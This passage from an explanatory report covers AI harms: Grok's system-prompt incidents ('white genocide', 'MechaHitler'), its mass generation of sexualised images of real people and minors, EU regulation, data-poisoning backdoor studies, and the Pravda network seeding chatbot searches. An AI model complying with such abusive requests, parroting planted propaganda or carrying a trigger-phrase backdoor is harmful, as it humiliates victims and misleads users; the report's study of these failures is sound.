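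Refugees have also asked Meta directly for help and filed a complaint under the guidelines for multinational companies issued by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One group asked the company to fund a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh as a remedy for harm. Facebook refused in 2021, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy. According to UN figures cited by Amnesty International, the Rohingya needed $70.5 million for education in 2022, and donors had provided 1.6% of that, or about $1.1 million.

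## Chatbots and image generators turned against people

Chatbots and image generators can produce hateful text or humiliating pictures themselves, whereas Myanmar's army had to write the propaganda that Facebook spread. The company that runs such a system can steer it towards producing such material, users can ask for it, and outsiders can plant text for the system to pick up. The best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI also owns, so people can send it requests in public and it replies publicly.

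### Instructions from the operator

When someone writes to a chatbot, the company's software adds a set of instructions, called the system prompt, before the message and gives both to the language model. The instructions might require a polite tone or forbid medical advice. The company can edit them in minutes without retraining the model, and the change affects every later conversation. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes him and lists the main incidents of that year.

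In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI, said Musk had not been involved, and reversed the change.

On 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of organised killings of white farmers in South Africa, but Musk had often promoted the idea. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on farms. Because the answers made nearly identical points, she concluded that somebody had written the topic into Grok's instructions. The instruction seems to have controlled the topic of the replies more reliably than their conclusions, since one reply to a baseball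 question added that South African courts had called the story "imagined".

xAI confirmed that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as Newsday (2025) reports. It did not say who had done it or why. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. This is good evidence that someone with access deliberately used a chatbot to push a racially charged claim, but no evidence that the company's management ordered it.

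Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are harder to explain. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a public instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", attacked people with Jewish surnames and recommended Hitler as the man to deal with them. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). NPR treated the instruction, which xAI removed the same day, as the apparent cause.

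xAI blamed something else. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Staff then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see when the bad behaviour stops. They identified three lines. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of neo-Nazi posts, reflecting the tone meant producing more of the same.

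The timing supports xAI's account, since the public instruction was in place for days before the worst posts, while the update came only hours before them. But outsiders could not repeat the ablations, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, which suggests that its staff suspected that line too. The two sets of instructions may have worked together. Two months earlier, xAI had promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompt without review. Either the July update skipped that review or the reviewers missed the problem.

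Instructions can only bring out what a model has learned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because companies first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Grok also learned partly from posts on X. Users were responsible too, as they had been in 2016, when people on Twitter got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release. xAI wanted a chatbot that was less cautious about offending people and gave it an account on a network with many antisemites, though nothing in the public record shows that anyone at the company wanted Grok to praise Hitler.

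An owner's opinions can also affect a chatbot's answers when nobody has written them into its instructions. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI admitted this and added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" (Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that xAI publishes Grok's prompts but reveals little about its training data, so outsiders can check only part of what shapes its answers.

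### Users who sexualised other people's photographs

Making a fake sexual picture of a real person used to require finding a suitable program, collecting photographs of the victim, creating the picture in private and then publishing it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this by replying to someone's photograph and telling Grok how to change it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok's integration into X removed the technical barriers and the gap between making a picture and distributing it.

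Such requests increased during December 2025 and rose sharply on the 31st, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, estimates how many of these were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a separate estimate. *Grok Unleashed* (2026), by the researcher Paul Bouchaud of the European organisation AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period, and its results are in the last row of the table.

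| Who counted | Images dated | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in underwear, swimwear or similar | 53% | None given |

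All three used AI models to sort the pictures. The New York Times reporters also checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked 100. With samples this large, chance hardly affects the percentages, so the differences come mainly from the definitions and dates. CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, which could include pictures people had requested of themselves at the beach. Newswav reported that CCDH could not tell whether people had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised. The totals are therefore good estimates of how many sexualised pictures Grok made, but not of how many people it was used against.

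CCDH's figure for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, or 0.5%, and from these estimated a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. When Bouchaud examined the youngest-looking people in his sample by hand, he found 30 pictures of girls and young women in minimal clothing. Most were teenagers who had posted their own photographs with innocent requests, after which other users asked Grok to sexualise them.

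Women were 81% of the people Bouchaud found in minimal clothing. This is partly because users asked for more pictures of women, who appeared in 74% of the images that showed a person. But users were also more likely to undress women. If everyone else in these images was a man, his percentages imply that about 60% of the women and 40% of the men were in minimal clothing.

### What xAI did about the images

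On 3 January 2026, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This places the blame on users, who did choose the victims. But *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, stresses that Grok complied with simple and direct requests, so users did not have to trick it. Musk's statement shows that he knew about the problem several days before the company restricted the feature. For at least those days, the company knowingly provided a tool that people were using to abuse others. On 6 January, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the network's history without mentioning the pictures.

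X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users on 8 or 9 January. The number of images fell sharply, but AI Forensics complained that the company had made money from the restriction instead of removing the function. In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

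The restrictions on X cut the share of Grok's images there that showed people in minimal clothing from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's separate website and app could still produce much more explicit material. Removing existing pictures was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

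Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people after the new rules. X refused their request for data, which researchers have a right to make under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), so they used research accounts to collect two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. An AI model screened the 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made a picture, and a person reviewed the 2,643 that it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

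The 65% and 3% figures cannot be compared to measure a fall in abuse, because this study used a much stricter definition than CCDH's. It also excluded pictures that had already disappeared and relied on a single reviewer to confirm each case, partly to spare other people from seeing the material. The study does show that X's announced safeguards were failing regularly. Many of the requests asked for a small change to clothing, pose or background that could look harmless on its own, so a filter that searches for explicit words would miss them. A filter would have to compare the original photograph with the requested result to catch them.

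Nine of the 839 users who requested the 1,526 images accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have prevented many of these cases by suspending the worst repeat offenders, although new offenders could have replaced them. Feminine-presenting people made up 80.9% of the targets, nearly the same share as in Bouchaud's sample. The study's model classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a check.

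Victims who report such pictures may get little help. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which X quickly removed images that researchers reported for breach of copyright, but after three weeks had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity. Months after xAI's promises, Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The article also mentions a class action filed in California in March 2026, which alleges that users altered pictures of apparent minors.

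### Skewed training data or users' choices

Image generators learn from pictures and captions collected from the internet, where women's bodies appear in sexual contexts far more often than men's. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, contained explicit terms. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models depicted female nudity more completely than male nudity, probably because their training data contained more of it.

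This skew can sexualise women even when the user hasn't asked for it. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gave only the prompt "woman" or "man" to the ten most downloaded image models on CivitAI, a website where people share models they have adapted. The women in the images were mostly nude, and the men were often in professional clothes. But enthusiasts had adapted most of these models from Stable Diffusion, and many of them wanted sexual images, so even this result partly reflects people's choices. Of all the models on the site that their makers had labelled "woman", 21% were also labelled "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those labelled "man".

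When people make fakes of a particular person, their own choices matter more than bias in the training data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating real people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of more than 2,000 analysed in detail, 96% imitated women. Somebody had to choose each woman, gather her photographs and train the model, so bias in the original training data could not have selected these women.

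On X, too, a user chose the photograph and described the change. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok appeared under another person's post. Only 30% of the requesters' profile pictures showed a recognisable face, and 83% of those people appeared to be men. Software that detects nudity tends to flag women more readily than men, which could exaggerate women's share of the victims. That bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Fontana and colleagues had a person review every flagged case and still found that four out of five targets were feminine-presenting.

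Users' choices therefore explain most of the targeting of women with Grok. Training data may explain why the software made the pictures so easily and convincingly. Researchers could measure the influence of training data by giving an image generator matched photographs of men and women with the same neutral request, such as changing the background, and checking whether it removes more of the women's clothing. The studies of Grok counted what users asked for and received, so they cannot separate the effect of training data from that of users' choices. Balanced training data would not have protected the victims, because a model that undresses men and women equally well would still have produced the pictures of women that users requested. xAI could have protected them by refusing the requests.

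### Regulators and the European ban

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the European Commission opened one under the DSA. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began its investigation on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

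The investigations have been slower. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok case in October. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The same month, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, argues that developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the case of Grok on X, the developer and the platform belong to the same company, so it could pass liability on only to users.

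Grok exposed a gap in European law. The DSA requires large platforms such as X to reduce the risks they create, but at the time it did not cover Grok's own website and app, where the most explicit images appeared. The EU has since added a ban to its AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), it prohibits AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put an AI system on the European market without adequate safeguards against creating such material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these safeguards.

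*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic fakes, including video and audio, that show the intimate parts of an identifiable person or depict them in sexually explicit activity, unless they have explicitly consented. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

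Under that wording, many of the pictures that Grok posted in January might be legal, because a woman in a bikini may not be showing intimate parts. AI Forensics had warned about this problem months earlier, noting that people can also humiliate a woman without nudity, for example by removing a Muslim woman's hijab. A broader ban would protect more victims but be harder to define, since lawmakers would have to decide when an edited picture of someone in ordinary clothes becomes abusive.

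Enforcement is also difficult. On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make such images, which found that new American regulation had not reduced activity on the forums.

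### Planting text in training data

Outsiders can influence a chatbot without using it. In data poisoning, someone publishes text in the hope that a company will train a model on it. The text can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in a conversation. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find the backdoor.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which presents evidence that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. The team trained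 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and included documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack did not work reliably.

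For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. Almost anyone could write that much text. Getting it into a company's training data is harder, because companies filter what they collect and an attacker cannot be sure which pages they will use. Commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and later training might remove the backdoor. The backdoor in this experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. One that made them rank résumés from one group lower would be discriminatory and far more harmful, but the experiment did not test whether 250 documents could create one.

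In another laboratory study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false information instead of a trigger. Replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to give harmful answers. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. In both studies, the researchers added the poison to the training data themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could do it.

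### The Pravda network

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so planted text can influence an answer as soon as a search finds it, without being used in training. This can happen by accident too. After the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok 4 sometimes gave that name when people asked for its surname, because it had no surname, searched the internet and found the jokes about its predecessor.

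The best-known suspected attempt to exploit chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but attracts few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that its articles are meant for search engines and AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, and some linked to the network's articles as sources.

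In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much less. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions with little reliable coverage. The researchers concluded that such gaps, known as data voids, explain the problem better than successful manipulation does.

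The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Its overall figure is therefore a poor measure of how often ordinary users get a false answer. The academic study used other questions and fewer chatbots, and took place some months later, when companies may already have responded to the bad publicity. Its 5% is probably closer to what most people would encounter, while NewsGuard's 33% is a better guide to how chatbots handle this network's propaganda when some of the prompts are leading or malicious.

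The disagreement about causes is also smaller than it seems. A network that publishes millions of articles will often be the only source on an obscure false claim, because reliable newspapers have no reason to write about something that never happened. The antisemitic groups that manipulated Google's image search exploited the same kind of gap, or data void. People can fill a data void deliberately, without access to anyone's training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it through a search, so neither test shows that the network has changed what any model learned in training.

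Later tests suggest that searching the web has brought new risks. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from the chatbots answering every question, when a year earlier they had declined to answer 31%. Among the answers they gave, the share with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. That October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 18% of their answers. Those answers did not necessarily repeat false claims, but readers who see Russian state media listed beside ordinary newspapers may trust both equally.
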